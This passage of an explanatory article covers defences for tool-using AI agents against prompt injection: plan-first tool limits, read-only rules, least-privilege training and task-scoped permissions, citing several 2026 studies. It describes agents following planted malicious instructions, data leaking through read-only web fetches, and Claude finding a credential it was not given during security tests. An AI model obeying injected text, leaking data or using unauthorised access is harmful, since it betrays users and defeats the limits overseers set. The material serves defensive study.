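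The 15% figure shows a drawback of a tight limit. The plan was hard for an attacker to influence because it came from the user's request alone, before the agent had read anything. But people don't always know at the start what a task will need. Someone who asks for a reply to a client may not know that the client's email refers to a file in Drive, and an agent whose plan included only the mail tools couldn't open that file.

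Read-only rules also have a gap. The 2026 study's version was based on the assumption that harm happens when an agent changes something or communicates with the outside, but the study acknowledges that an attack could leak data through reading tools alone. For example, a tool that fetches a web page can reveal information in the address it requests.

### Are these attacks still a problem for newer models?

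How often agents follow malicious instructions varies a lot. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (March 2026) tested four models, with 500 attempts against each when it worked one step at a time and another 500 when it made a plan first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the malicious instructions more than 90% of the time when they worked one step at a time. Planning first helped three of the four models, but the paper notes that it can also make an agent worse at handling surprises.

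They concluded that more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, because they are better at following complicated instructions. That conclusion already looks dated. In the November study, a newer agent with no added defense read all 20 injections and followed none of them, which fits Anthropic's results for its own latest models. Twenty attempts are too few to show that an agent is safe, since an agent that follows 10% of injections would still follow none of 20 about one time in eight.

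If the newest models resist nearly all the planted attacks, a tool limit will seem to add little in this kind of test. *Sapien* (2026) argues that such tests confuse the limit's protection with the model's own resistance. It instead assumes that an attacker can control most of what the agent does, then checks whether the rules would still allow the harmful action. It also uses another AI agent to search for a way around the rules.

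A company's assistant may run on a different model next month, and the company can't control how well that model resists an attack. A rule that forbids sending to unknown addresses applies to every model. It also applies when the assistant makes a mistake that no attacker caused.

Developers can also train an agent to request less access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a model trained this way was compared with the original under the same rules and prompt. It scored 34.12 percentage points higher on "safe success", which measures finishing tasks without taking unneeded authority, and its ordinary success rate also rose. The training carried over less well to unfamiliar tools, where the model needed explicit instructions, and it would not protect against a stolen token.

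*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for a firmer approach, in which software works out which permissions a task needs when assigning it and gives the agent only those. An agent can't misuse a credential that doesn't exist in its system, but it may find one it wasn't given, as Claude did during Anthropic's security tests. A company that withholds a password from its assistant therefore also has to keep that password out of the files the assistant can open.

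*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these limits by how many calls they wrongly refuse and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they stop. By that standard, the plan that left out a needed tool in 15% of tasks could be tolerable if the assistant can ask for the missing tool and the user is there to respond, since the user would get an extra prompt on about one task in seven. It could be useless for unattended work, because those tasks would stall.
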